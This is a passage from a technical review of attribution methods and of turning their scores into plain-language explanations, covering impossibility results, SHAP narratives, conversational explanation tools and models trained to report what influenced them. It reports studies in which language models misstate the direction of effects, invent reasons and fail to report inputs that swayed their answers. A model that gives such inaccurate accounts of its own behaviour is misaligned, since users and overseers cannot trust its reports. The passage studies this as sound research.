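The first term multiplies each feature's slope at the input by that feature's distance from the baseline $x'$ ($\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication). The second term is the score for the remainder $R$, the part of the model that a straight-line approximation at the input misses. For $g$, the first term is −2 × 1 = −2. The remainder is $-3(x - 1)^2$, which rises from −3 at the baseline to 0 at the input, so its score is +3. The total is 1, which is positive even though the slope is negative, because the remainder's score outweighs the first term. For $f$, the remainder is zero and the score equals the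 slope.

The practical question is therefore how large the remainder is for a real model. When every feature lies between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that its contribution is at most

$$\frac{L \, d}{2} \, M$$

where $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, $d$ is the number of features and $L$ measures how strongly the method's scores react to a change in the model. This guarantee is probably too loose to reassure anyone about a language model. A prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096 embedding numbers each has 81,920 features, so the bound is small only if the curvature is tiny. A loose bound doesn't prove that the remainder is large either.

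Nguyen's deletion tests, in which Integrated Gradients usually beat random rankings, are consistent with the theorem. The tests measured the effect of removing words, which moves the text towards the baseline. A method can do well on that task and still be useless for predicting the effect of replacing words.

Another reply is that some methods don't meet the theorem's premises. Nguyen points out that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients when it is used on mixture-of-experts models, because its scores there don't add up to the total the theorem requires. On a diffusion language model, the gap between the actual and required totals generally shrank with more steps, to 13% at 2,048 steps for one version, so the method came closer to meeting the premise there. Whether the theorem applies can therefore depend on how the model generates text.

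Other researchers have deliberately dropped the theorem's premises. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method for large models that does not require token scores to add up to the prediction, and cites the theorem as a main motivation for this design.

This proof of failure doesn't apply to a method that violates completeness, but that isn't evidence that the method's scores predict the model's behaviour. Random scores also violate completeness. Nor is there reason to expect the error on mixture-of-experts models to show what a changed input would do. A method needs evidence that it works for the task at hand, such as a test in which its scores correctly predict the effect of replacing parts of the input.

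### Equally good models with different rankings

A second impossibility result concerns rankings when features carry nearly the same information. It comes from a 2026 preprint and, unlike the first theorem, which was published in *PNAS*, doesn't have the backing of peer review. However, the proof is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose that salary and bonus, measured on suitable scales, are always equal in a bank's data. One model computes 0.7 × salary + 0.3 × bonus, and another computes 0.3 × salary + 0.7 × bonus. Their predictions are identical for every applicant in the data, so the data give no reason to prefer either. An attribution method ranks salary first for one model and bonus first for the other. Now suppose that someone wants a ranking with three properties:

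- It is faithful, which here means that it puts the feature with the higher score first for whichever model is in use.
- It is stable, so it stays the same for every equally good model.
- It is complete in the sense that it puts one of the two features above the other, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

A complete ranking must put either salary or bonus first. Stability requires the same order for both models, but that order contradicts one model's scores. The result extends this argument to any collection of models in which the order of each pair of closely related features varies between models. One solution is to average the scores over many trained models and report a tie between features whose order keeps changing.

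The premise doesn't hold for every set of correlated features. In one of the preprint's experiments, 25 models were trained on simulated loan applications that included several correlated kinds of income. For about 43% of the refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the bank used. But with real data from the lender Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other.

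This result matters much less than the first to a user asking about one fixed language model. The patient wants to know why this chatbot recommended an urgent appointment, not what a retrained version would have relied on. If the ranking only has to describe one model, it can give up stability and follow that model's scores. Faithfulness, as the preprint defines it, requires the ranking to match those scores whether or not they reflect what drove the output.

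Stability matters when someone draws conclusions beyond the fixed model. If a bank retrains its system, it may give different reasons to two applicants with identical files. Researchers need the same caution when they use scores from an open model to explain a closed chatbot. The preprint offers only weak evidence about text. When a small language model was trained five times on film reviews, about 15% of neighbouring word pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons, but the words were ranked by attention weights.

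Closely related features can also make attribution scores misleading within a single model. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, reports that when features were even mildly dependent, attribution methods often pushed some of the top three drivers of an outcome far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Features with little or no real importance often took their place. This may be partly due to the models rather than the methods. For example, if salary determines whether people repay but the model has learned to use bonus instead, a high score for bonus correctly describes the model even though bonus doesn't determine repayment.

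### Which conclusions a score supports

An explanation has to state the target, the baseline and the method before anyone can draw a reliable conclusion from its scores. If it does, and the calculation is accurate, these conclusions are safe:

- With leave-one-out, removing this part and keeping the rest would change the target by the amount of the score, in the opposite direction to its sign.
- With Shapley values, this part accounts for the stated share of the difference from the baseline, under the method's rule for dividing interactions. The same holds for Integrated Gradients if the scores add up to that difference.
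- With a signed gradient, a tiny change to one embedding number would move the target in the indicated direction. No actual word may correspond to that change.
- If the ranking has done well in deletion tests on similar texts, removing the highest-scoring words will usually lower the target faster than removing random ones.

These conclusions need further evidence:

- "A different word here would have changed the answer." Someone has to run the model with that word.
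- "More of the same would have helped more." A positive score for an income of 2,000 doesn't show how the model treats an income of 3,000.
- "The model ignored this part because its score is close to zero." Another passage may contain the same information, or positive and negative effects may cancel out.
- "A salaried job would have secured the loan." Even a successful test with the word "salaried" shows only how the model responds to that word. A real change of job could also alter the applicant's income and other details in the file.
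- "Another model, or the next version of this one, would rely on the same words." That requires new scores from the other model.

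## Turning scores into sentences

A leave-one-out score of −1 for "self-employed" doesn't show what effect the word "salaried" would have had, but few loan applicants would know that. Most will never see the score, only a sentence such as "Being self-employed counted against you", which a person or a program has to write. Researchers call this translation of scores into sentences "verbalization".

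An explanation in words can go wrong in three places:

- Between the model and the scores. The attribution method may give "self-employed" a score that doesn't reflect what drove the output, for example because Integrated Gradients ran with too few steps.
- Between the scores and the text. The writer may report that "self-employed" helped the application when its score is negative.
- Between the text and the reader. The sentence may report the score correctly, but the applicant may conclude that a salaried job would have secured the loan.

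Errors can occur in the scores, in the sentence that reports them, or in the reader's understanding, and a check on one does not catch errors in the others. Deletion tests check only the scores. A program that compares the sentence with the scores will pass an accurate report of a meaningless score, and an applicant can still misread a sentence that passes both checks.

### Judging a verbalization

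Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, describe the path from model to text with two functions. An attribution method $e$, which they call the explainer, takes the words $W$ and the model $m$ and returns one score per word. A verbalizer $v$ then turns the words and scores into text:

$$S = e(W, m), \qquad S_V = v(W, S)$$

The second formula does not include the model. The verbalizer uses only the words and their scores, so it cannot correct a wrong score.

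Feldhus and colleagues name four qualities that a verbalization should have. Explainer-faithfulness means that it reports the scores accurately, without mentioning words that aren't in the text or getting the sign of a score wrong. Simulatability means that a person or another model can use it to predict the explained model's output. The verbalization should also be plausible and concise, since a sentence about every score would overwhelm readers.

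To measure how much a concise text leaves out, they define coverage, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words it mentions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ mentioned}} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

One of their examples contains the scores "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". If these were the only words, the absolute scores would add up to 1.35. A sentence that mentions "definitely" and "girl" would cover 1.06 of this, or 79%. The coverage would be the same if the sentence wrongly claimed that both words supported the prediction, so the signs need a separate check.

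### Templates and GPT-3.5

Feldhus and colleagues compared two ways of writing the text. Their template method needs no language model:

1. Move a window of a few tokens along the text and try different selections of tokens within it, either side by side or with gaps.
2. Keep a selection if its average score is high compared with the highest-scoring tokens in the text.
3. Add the highest-scoring single tokens, join neighbours into phrases, and keep the phrases with the most coverage.
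4. Insert these phrases into a hand-written sentence, such as "The words … and … are most important."

The method is faithful to the explainer by design, because it can only quote high-scoring words from the text. It is also fast, taking less than two minutes on an ordinary processor for 25,000 film reviews. However, the sentences are repetitive and don't indicate why a word might matter.

In the other method, GPT-3.5 was given the text with a score in brackets after each word, along with the classifier's prediction, and was asked for a brief explanation based on the scores. Earlier, when it received the words and scores as separate lists, it had more often matched a score to the wrong word.

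The study is now mainly of historical interest. It covered two BERT classifiers, one that sorted IMDb film reviews into positive and negative and another that sorted AG News articles into four topics. The scores came from Integrated Gradients. Ten people guessed each classifier's prediction from the text and one explanation, and rated how easy the explanation was to understand from 1 to 7. All ten had a background in computational linguistics, so they were not laypeople, though they had little or no experience with explanation methods.

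| Explanation | IMDb: correct guesses | AG News: correct guesses | IMDb: ease | AG News: ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.75% | 79.83% | 4.35 | 5.02 |
| Template | 87.5% | 79.50% | 4.67 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.06% | 77.60% | 5.88 | 5.77 |

Participants found GPT-3.5's explanations easiest to understand on both datasets, but these explanations led to the most correct guesses only on film reviews. Participants always saw the full text, and most people can guess whether a review is positive just by reading it. Because the study had no condition without an explanation, the results don't show how much any explanation helped.

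The texts the classifiers got wrong are more informative, since a reader who ignores the explanation will tend to guess the correct label instead of the predicted one. On these texts, GPT-3.5's explanations did better than heatmaps for film reviews (84.65% to 74.49%) and worse for news (64.53% to 70.17%). GPT-3.5 also had an advantage over the templates because it was given the prediction. Feldhus and colleagues deleted the label and similar words from its explanations, but the remaining words could still hint at the answer.

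GPT-3.5 made errors that the templates could not make. It once replaced "good premise" in a review with "bad premise", which reversed the meaning of the evidence. It also interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of its explanations for film reviews, compared with all of them for news. The label "negative" probably caused the confusion. If a classifier labels a review negative, a word like "wonderful" gets a negative score because it counts against that label. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that the classifier had chosen "negative" because of words with strongly negative scores, when those words actually counted against the label.

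In an automated test, Feldhus and colleagues trained another language model to predict the classifier's output from the verbalization alone. It was right for 94.26% of film reviews when the verbalizations came from templates and 81.25% when they came from GPT-3.5, and the gap was larger for news. However, the two figures may come from different sets of reviews. The human study used 80 reviews, deliberately including many of BERT's mistakes. The GPT-3.5 result is exactly 65 out of 80, but the template result doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 80.

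In a questionnaire, participants said they valued summaries and associations, such as a remark that certain words relate to business, but they had little interest in numerical scores. The language model draws these summaries and associations from its general knowledge rather than from the scores, so the parts of the explanations that people liked most were also the hardest to check.

### Narratives about tables

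Most later work on verbalization explains models of tabular data, where every input is a row with named columns such as income, age and loan duration. In these systems, a language model writes the explanation of a different and usually much simpler model. The scores typically come from SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced XAIstories, which turns such scores into short narratives. More than 90% of a surveyed general audience found the SHAP narratives convincing, which is evidence of plausibility. In a credit-scoring test, people answered significantly more comprehension questions correctly with a narrative than with SHAP values alone. This is better evidence that the narratives helped readers, but it doesn't show whether they would make better decisions.

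*Explingo* (2024) uses two language-model components, a Narrator and a Grader. The Narrator receives each feature's name, value and SHAP score, along with a few sample narratives that set the style for the application. The Grader rates the resulting narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the narratives did particularly well on accuracy and completeness but were sometimes less concise.

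A grade doesn't identify which statement is wrong. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes a more specific check, in which a second language model extracts the narrative's claims about each feature without seeing the scores. Ordinary code can then compare the feature's claimed rank, sign of effect and value with the SHAP table.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built this check into a system that corrects its own drafts. In one example, a narrative explained a prediction about a student's exam result. It gave the student's rating for going out as 5 instead of 4, described weekend drinking as a positive influence when its score was negative, and swapped the ranks of two features. The system extracts these claims, compares them with the table and sends the mismatches back to the language model for another draft.

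He and Martens tested several versions of the system on 100 narratives about exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. Each narrative covered the four most important features. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simplest design, which reported only the type of error and the feature it affected, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. They had deliberately started from the worst of four sets of drafts, so there were many errors to correct.

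A design with added requests for smoother writing did much worse, with 28 narratives still unfaithful after two revisions. Advice about style sometimes conflicted with the scores. For instance, grouping similar features could change their order of importance, and making the story more logical could reverse the direction of an effect.

The same extraction step guides the revisions and counts the remaining errors, so an error it misses stays in the narrative and makes the reported result look better than it is. He and Martens reviewed the narratives the system still flagged and found that some were arguably correct. They did not check the approved narratives for missed errors, citing earlier tests that had found none.

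The check also can't verify reasons the language model adds. In one narrative, the language model wrote that a football team's 22 fouls had hurt a player's chances of an award, "likely reflecting a lack of discipline". The SHAP table contained the number of fouls and their effect on the prediction, but nothing about discipline.

### Who gets the wrong explanation

Reasons of this kind can influence how a language model reports the scores. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked five language models to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. They sampled 100 people from each of four datasets and gave the models the three features with the largest SHAP scores. The classifiers had not used protected attributes such as sex, age and race, but the researchers included these in some prompts to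 see whether the explanations changed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the direction of an effect correctly in 98.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 94.4%, and GPT-4o mini in only 71.2%. Most errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores.

In the promotion data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. About half of the women and a quarter of the men had one to five years of experience. As a result, the model described the direction of the most important feature correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

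Hiding protected attributes from the language model would not have prevented this, because the errors came from the experience column. Van den Bulck and colleagues confirmed the cause by testing a similar difference between younger and older employees. When they changed only the younger employees' stated age, accuracy fell only from 34% to 32%.

Giving the model protected attributes changed what some narratives covered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given an applicant's race, its narratives for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants stated that race and gender had played no role in the law school decision. The statement was true, but it used up part of a 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when the model was not given their race.

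Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models, showed no significant differences between groups when the prompts left out protected attributes. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences. It also had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether these narratives would change how applicants understand or contest decisions.

### From columns to tokens

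Narrating the scores of a text-generating model is harder, partly because there are more features. The tables in He and Martens' tests had between 8 and 40 features, so a narrative about four of them could cover a large part of the attribution. A document of 100 sentences can have 2,000 tokens, and four of those may account for very little of it. Feldhus and colleagues used only texts of up to 80 tokens in their human study, and left out those whose attribution was spread too evenly.

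Columns also have names and typical values, so a narrator can explain that an applicant asked for a 48-month loan while approved applicants asked for about 18 months on average. A token such as "usty" has no name beyond its own characters and no average to compare it with. If "the" occurs 50 times in a document, calling "the" important doesn't identify which occurrence matters.

In Nguyen's measurements, chat-template tokens received 36% of the attribution, much of it on a marker with no content. A sentence about that marker would be faithful to the explainer but useless to a patient. Leaving such tokens out is reasonable, but it limits what the developer can claim. "Chest pain mattered most" would misreport the full set of scores, whereas "Of the words in your message, 'chest pain' had the highest score" would be accurate. Leaving the tokens out also raises coverage. If the words in an explanation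 hold 20% of all the attribution, their coverage rises to 0.20 / 0.64, or 31%, without any change to the text.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool that describes a text-generating model's token scores in prose. A second model, which can process both images and text, receives the heatmap and a summary of the highest scores and writes an explanation. The tool then splits the explanation into individual claims and checks them against the scores, partly with ordinary code and partly with the model that wrote them. Depending on the attribution method, 87% to 92% of the claims passed.

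In one published example, a tool verified an explanation that went beyond the scores. For a prompt about the capital of France, the highest-scoring tokens were a full stop, "The" and "Gof", which is the word "of" with a garbled symbol for the space before it. According to the explanation, "The" set a formal tone, and "Gof" helped connect "capital" with "France", leading to the correct answer, "Paris". The tool marked both claims as verified because the tokens' scores were above a threshold. The scores support the claim that these tokens had influence, but they don't show that "The" set a tone or that "Gof" connected two words.

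Whole sentences avoid many of these problems, because they are readable on their own and there are fewer of them. Rezaee and colleagues chose sentences over what they call "noisy tokens" for a similar reason. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested the choice on three language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They used MExGen to find the most influential sentence or token for an answer and inserted it into a template. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then had to predict how the explained model would answer a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

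| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with the top sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template with the top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top evidence rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

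Quoting the top sentence helped far more than quoting the top token, and quoting both was less useful than quoting the sentence alone. Fluent rewriting helped only a little, perhaps because a paraphrase loses the exact wording of the evidence.

Much of the value of Llama's step-by-step reasoning came from what it revealed about the passage rather than about Llama, since it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. The same could be true of the quoted sentences. When Hong and Roth trained a small model on the explanations instead of showing them to GPT-5-mini, only the step-by-step reasoning helped consistently. They did not test the explanations on people, who might be able to use a highlighted word that GPT-5-mini could not.

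### Two sentences about "good"

The phrase "not good" shows how an accurate report of a score can still mislead. The sentiment model gives the phrase −2, "not" alone −0.5, "good" alone +2 and the empty text 0. A program that fills a template according to the sign of the score for "good" would produce these sentences:

| Method | Score for "good" | Sentence from the template |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values | +0.25 | "The word 'good' made the rating more positive." |
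| Leave-one-out | −1.5 | "The word 'good' made the rating more negative." |

The sentences contradict each other, yet each accurately matches its explainer's output. A reader who got them from two different tools would assume one of the tools was broken.

A more fluent verbalizer could make the explanation worse by adding a false consequence, such as "The word 'good' made the rating slightly more positive, so the text would have scored lower without it." The first half correctly reports the sign of the Shapley value, but removing "good" raises the score from −2 to −0.5.

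An accurate sentence has to include the comparison behind the number. The Shapley values could be reported as "Compared with an empty text, 'not good' lowers the rating by 2 points. When the method divides this change between the two words, 'not' accounts for a fall of 2.25 and 'good' for a rise of 0.25." The leave-one-out score could be reported as "If you delete 'good' and keep 'not', the rating rises by 1.5 points."

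Neither of these would mean much to most readers. The model's four outputs support a simpler explanation: "On its own, 'good' makes the rating more positive. After 'not', it makes the rating more negative." It doesn't use an attribution score. With longer texts, nobody can run every combination of words, but the scores can suggest which few to run.

### Explaining one figure in a summary

Suppose the office worker's summary contains the sentence "Delivery costs rose by 18% last year", and the worker doesn't remember seeing that figure in the report. The following numbers are invented.

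The developer must first decide what to explain. The worker is asking about one figure, so the target is the probability that the model writes "18%" at that point in the summary. The developer keeps the preceding summary text fixed and scores only sentences from the report. A method like ContextCite gives by far the highest score to a sentence on page 14: "Spending on freight and couriers grew from £2.0 million to £2.36 million."

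A language model given this score might write, "The AI took the 18% from page 14 because it recognized freight as a key cost." The sentence is fluent, but the figure does not appear on page 14, and the score contains no information about what the model recognized.

The score is also only an estimate from random removals, so the developer measures the effect directly. With the whole report in place, "18%" has a probability of 91%. Without the sentence on page 14, it has a probability of 4%, and without any of the report, 2%. The developer also checks the arithmetic and confirms that 2.36 is 18% more than 2.0. The explanation could then be:

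> The 18% in the summary is not in the report. It appears to come from a sentence on page 14, which gives spending on freight and couriers as £2.0 million in one year and £2.36 million in the next, an increase of 18%. When the software hid that sentence and left everything else unchanged, the AI system was very unlikely to write "18%" at this point in the summary. This test does not show how the system got from the two amounts to the percentage, why it mentioned delivery costs, or whether the amounts on page 14 are correct.

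The opening repeats the worker's question, so the worker can see if the software has answered a different one. The explanation leaves out the attribution score, which helped find the sentence but would mean nothing to the worker. It describes what the software removed and what happened, and a colleague with access to the model could repeat the removal.

The unknowns are specific to this case, so the worker knows what is left to check. They can compare the amounts on page 14 with the company's accounts and decide whether "delivery costs" is a fair name for spending on freight and couriers. With only a general warning that AI can make mistakes, the worker would not know what to check.

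The wording has to change if the removals give a different result:

| Probability of "18%" without the top sentence | Probability without the whole report | What the explanation can state |
|---|---|---|
| much lower | much lower | "The system relied on this sentence for the figure." |
| almost the same | much lower | "The figure depends on the report, but not on this sentence alone. The same information may appear in several places." |
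| almost the same | almost the same | "The system did not need the report to write this figure at this point. Check it before you use it." |

In the last case, the developer should not tell users that the model invented the figure, because an earlier sentence of the summary, which stayed fixed during the test, may already contain the 18%. The developer would have to run the same test on that sentence.

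## Conversational tools and models trained to report what influenced them

The explanation of the 18% in the summary covers only what the office worker asked about. The worker may next want to know why the summary mentions delivery costs, or how it would have changed if the amounts on page 14 had been different. A fixed explanation doesn't cover these questions, so researchers have built tools that accept follow-up questions in everyday language.

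### From a question to an operation

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, present a tool for classifiers of tabular data, such as a model that predicts diabetes from age, glucose level and body mass index (BMI). It handles a question in three steps:

1. A small language model translates the question into a command. "How important is BMI for patients over 30?" becomes a filter that keeps patients over 30, followed by an operation that ranks BMI among the features. The software blocks every token that would break the grammar of the command language, so it can always run the result.
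2. Ordinary code runs the command on the classifier and its data.
3. The code inserts the results into a template.

The language model produces a command rather than the answer, so it can't generate a false score. If the command is wrong, the user gets a correct answer to a different question. On test questions about three datasets, the best version produced exactly the intended command 64% to 77% of the time. For combinations of operations absent from its training data, it did so 24% to 51% of the time.

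In a published conversation, a user asks a conversational tool what a diabetes classifier predicts for patients over 30 and what would happen if their BMI rose by 10. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user then asks how important BMI is for this group, and the tool gives it an average rank of 2.86 among eight features. The percentages come from running the classifier on the data before and after the change, so they show how a higher BMI would affect its predictions, which the rank from an attribution method can't.

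TalkToModel also chooses the attribution method, unless the user requests a particular one. It runs KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME, makes small random changes to the features that each ranks highest, and keeps the method whose top features change the prediction most. This test ignores the signs of the scores, so it could select a method that is wrong about whether a patient's glucose level counted for or against diabetes.

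*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the design to text. The tool explains three BERT-type classifiers, including one that detects offensive tweets. If a user asks which tokens matter most, the tool runs Integrated Gradients on the text and reports the top tokens or sentences. The user can also ask for an edited text that would get a different label. When a question fits several operations, or doesn't identify the text it is about, the tool asks for clarification.

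InterroLang also offers free-text rationales, which a separate language model writes from the text and the classifier's label. This model has no access to the classifier's scores or internals, so a rationale can sound reasonable even if it doesn't reflect what led to the label.

### User studies and successors

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. Their participants were 45 healthcare workers, almost all without experience in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool:

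| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct answers among these | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: correct answers among these | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds. A typical question was whether glucose was more important than age for one patient's prediction. Answering this with the dashboard takes several clicks, and two questions about top features accounted for almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with it. The study therefore shows that people found results more easily by asking for them, but it did not test whether they understood what a feature's importance means.

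The evidence for InterroLang is weaker. Ten students tried the tool and rated its free-text rationales helpful 62.5% of the time, compared with 42% for token scores. Six people, including four of the paper's authors, also guessed the classifiers' labels. They were right in 94.7% of cases with rationales and 91.4% with token scores. However, they usually saw several explanations before guessing, and the model that generated the rationales already had access to the label. The study also reports no results for guesses made without an explanation.

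Feldhus and colleagues suggested that a single language model might one day run the whole dialogue by calling the explanation methods as tools. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for TalkToModel without changing the explanation methods. People in their user study completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. This improvement comes from the conversation, so it isn't evidence that the scores are more faithful. Because a language model now phrases the results, the researchers also checked whether the model's replies match them.

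*Explanation Navigator* (2026) starts from a similar design, in which a language model selects an explanation operation and code runs it. It addresses the problem of people reading more into an explanation than it supports. For example, a loan applicant might take a negative score for "self-employed" to mean that a salaried job would have secured the loan.

Easier access to explanations can also make people trust a system too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) found that a conversational interface improved understanding and raised trust compared with a dashboard. Users relied too heavily on the AI system with both interfaces, and conversations powered by a language model made this worse.

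### Choosing which phrases to score

In these tools, users choose the question but have little control over which pieces of text receive scores. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users mark the pieces themselves. The user writes a prompt, defines a test for the answer, such as whether it contains "no", and divides the text into words, phrases, sentences or larger spans. CafGa then removes random combinations of spans, collects ten answers to each altered text, and uses KernelSHAP to score the spans by their effect on the share of answers that pass the test. It needs only the model's text output, so it works with closed models.

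In one example, a restaurant serves only steak tartare and a customer doesn't want to eat raw meat. GPT-4o mini correctly advises against the restaurant. The user first scores whole sentences, and the two highest-scoring sentences contain the relevant facts along with other details. The user then scores phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately, and these get high scores.

Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning, but the scores support only the weaker claim that these phrases influenced the answer. They don't show that the model connected tartare with raw meat. The user could test this by replacing "steak tartare" with a cooked dish and running the model again.

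CafGa also draws deletion and insertion curves. They plot the distance from the original prediction, so a good deletion curve rises early and a good insertion curve falls early. The horizontal axis counts words instead of spans, because otherwise a user could mark 80% of the text as one span and appear to have found the decisive evidence in a single step.

In the restaurant example, the finer division raised the fidelity score based on these curves from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge some circularity, because the scores and the curves both come from removing text. Users could also keep redrawing the spans until the curves look good.

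Six people with machine-learning experience and four novices tried the tool after watching a tutorial video. None had used attribution methods before. They rated it on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Novices | Machine-learning group |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Easy to learn | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Helpful for understanding the model | 6.3 | 5.8 |

Boyle and colleagues attribute the novices' difficulties to the concepts they had to understand before using the tool. Someone who only wants to know why a model rejected a restaurant must first turn that question into a test, decide which phrases belong together, and learn to read a curve. The novices still rated the tool as very helpful, but there were only four of them, and the study did not check what they had understood.

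Four other machine-learning experts then compared the participants' heatmaps with automatic ones. They chose the participants' versions in 64% of comparisons, those from MExGen in 28%, and those from PartitionSHAP, which groups neighbouring words, in 8%. The votes measure how plausible the experts found the heatmaps and don't test whether the heatmaps were faithful to the model.

### Asking the model without measuring anything

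A patient using a chatbot will probably just ask it, "Did the medicine I mentioned affect your advice?" Unless the model has special training or a measurement to draw on, its reply is an ordinary self-explanation, and it has not compared its advice with and without the medicine.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report being influenced by information supplied with a question when, and only when, it did influence them. Most of the eleven frontier models rarely reported information that had influenced them, and the others reported being influenced by information that had made no difference. The patient could therefore miss that the medicine mattered, or believe it mattered when the advice would have been the same without it.

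### GPT-4o as an attribution method for another model

A language model can also act as the attribution method for a separate model, with measurements to work from. Lokker (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, tested GPT-4o in this role. The explained model was a BERT-type classifier that judges whether a medical study is methodologically rigorous. The test used 200 articles with about 81,000 tokens in total, and worked as follows:

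1. GPT-4o called a function that masked each token in turn and returned the classifier's prediction.
2. In ten further rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask, based on the results so far.
3. It wrote a score for every token, in batches of 20, with all the earlier results still in its prompt.

In one version, GPT-4o received only the positions of the tokens. In the other, it also received the tokens themselves and the criteria for rigour. To compare methods, Lokker masked the tokens in order of their scores and averaged how far the classifier's probability moved in the predicted direction:

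| Method | Average movement | Correlation with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 | 0.004 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed only moderately with each other, but both clearly outperformed GPT-4o. For tokens with negative scores, GPT-4o's results were worse than zero, meaning that masking those tokens tended to move the prediction the wrong way. Lokker checked whether GPT-4o had swapped the signs, but reversing every sign made the overall results worse.

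GPT-4o had enough data. For a 512-token text, it received one altered version for every token and at least 100 more, while SHAP needed only 86 in total. The one-per-token versions were enough for a few lines of code to calculate leave-one-out scores by subtraction. The weak point was probably that GPT-4o had to combine a long list of numbers and write them out as text. It was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per article.

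The study tested one older model with one general prompting approach, so a newer model might do better. Even so, there is little reason to leave the arithmetic to a language model. In TalkToModel and SimXAI, the language model chooses the operation and code does the calculation.

### Training a model on the results of removals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use measurements to train a model instead of putting them in its prompt. The training has four steps:

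1. Take a multiple-choice question $c$ and add a hint $h$, such as "Hint: The answer is B". The letter is random, so the hint is often wrong.
2. Run the model to be explained, $M$, with the hint and again without it.
3. Record the result as a sentence. It states either that the answer would change to a particular letter without the hint, or that it would stay the same.
4. Train a second model, the explainer $E$, to produce this sentence from the question and the hint. The explainer doesn't see either of $M$'s answers.

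If $r$ is the recorded sentence, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c,h}\big[\log p_E(r \mid c, h)\big]$$

This makes the correct sentence as probable as possible, on average. The measurement is a form of leave-one-out, but it produces a new answer instead of a score.

In the main experiment, $M$ was Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained on 12,642 questions and tested on 1,395 others. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in 67% of the test cases. As explainers, they compared a trained copy of Qwen, a trained copy of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen without this training. They also repeated the experiment with Llama as the explained model:

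| Explained model | Explainer | Whole sentence correct | Change or no change (F1) | Answer without the hint correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Qwen | Llama, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen | Qwen, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |
| Llama | Llama, trained | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% |
| Llama | Qwen, trained | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% |
| Llama | Llama, untrained | 8.1% | 33.4 | 15.5% |

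The F1 score in the middle column gives equal weight to changed and unchanged answers. For Qwen, a program that always predicted a change would score about 40.

Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 96.4% of the unchanged cases, so more than 20% of its sentences should have been entirely correct. The reported figure is 8.9%, which may come from a stricter count or a different set of questions. The large gain from training is still clear in the other two columns.

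### Why a model might explain itself better

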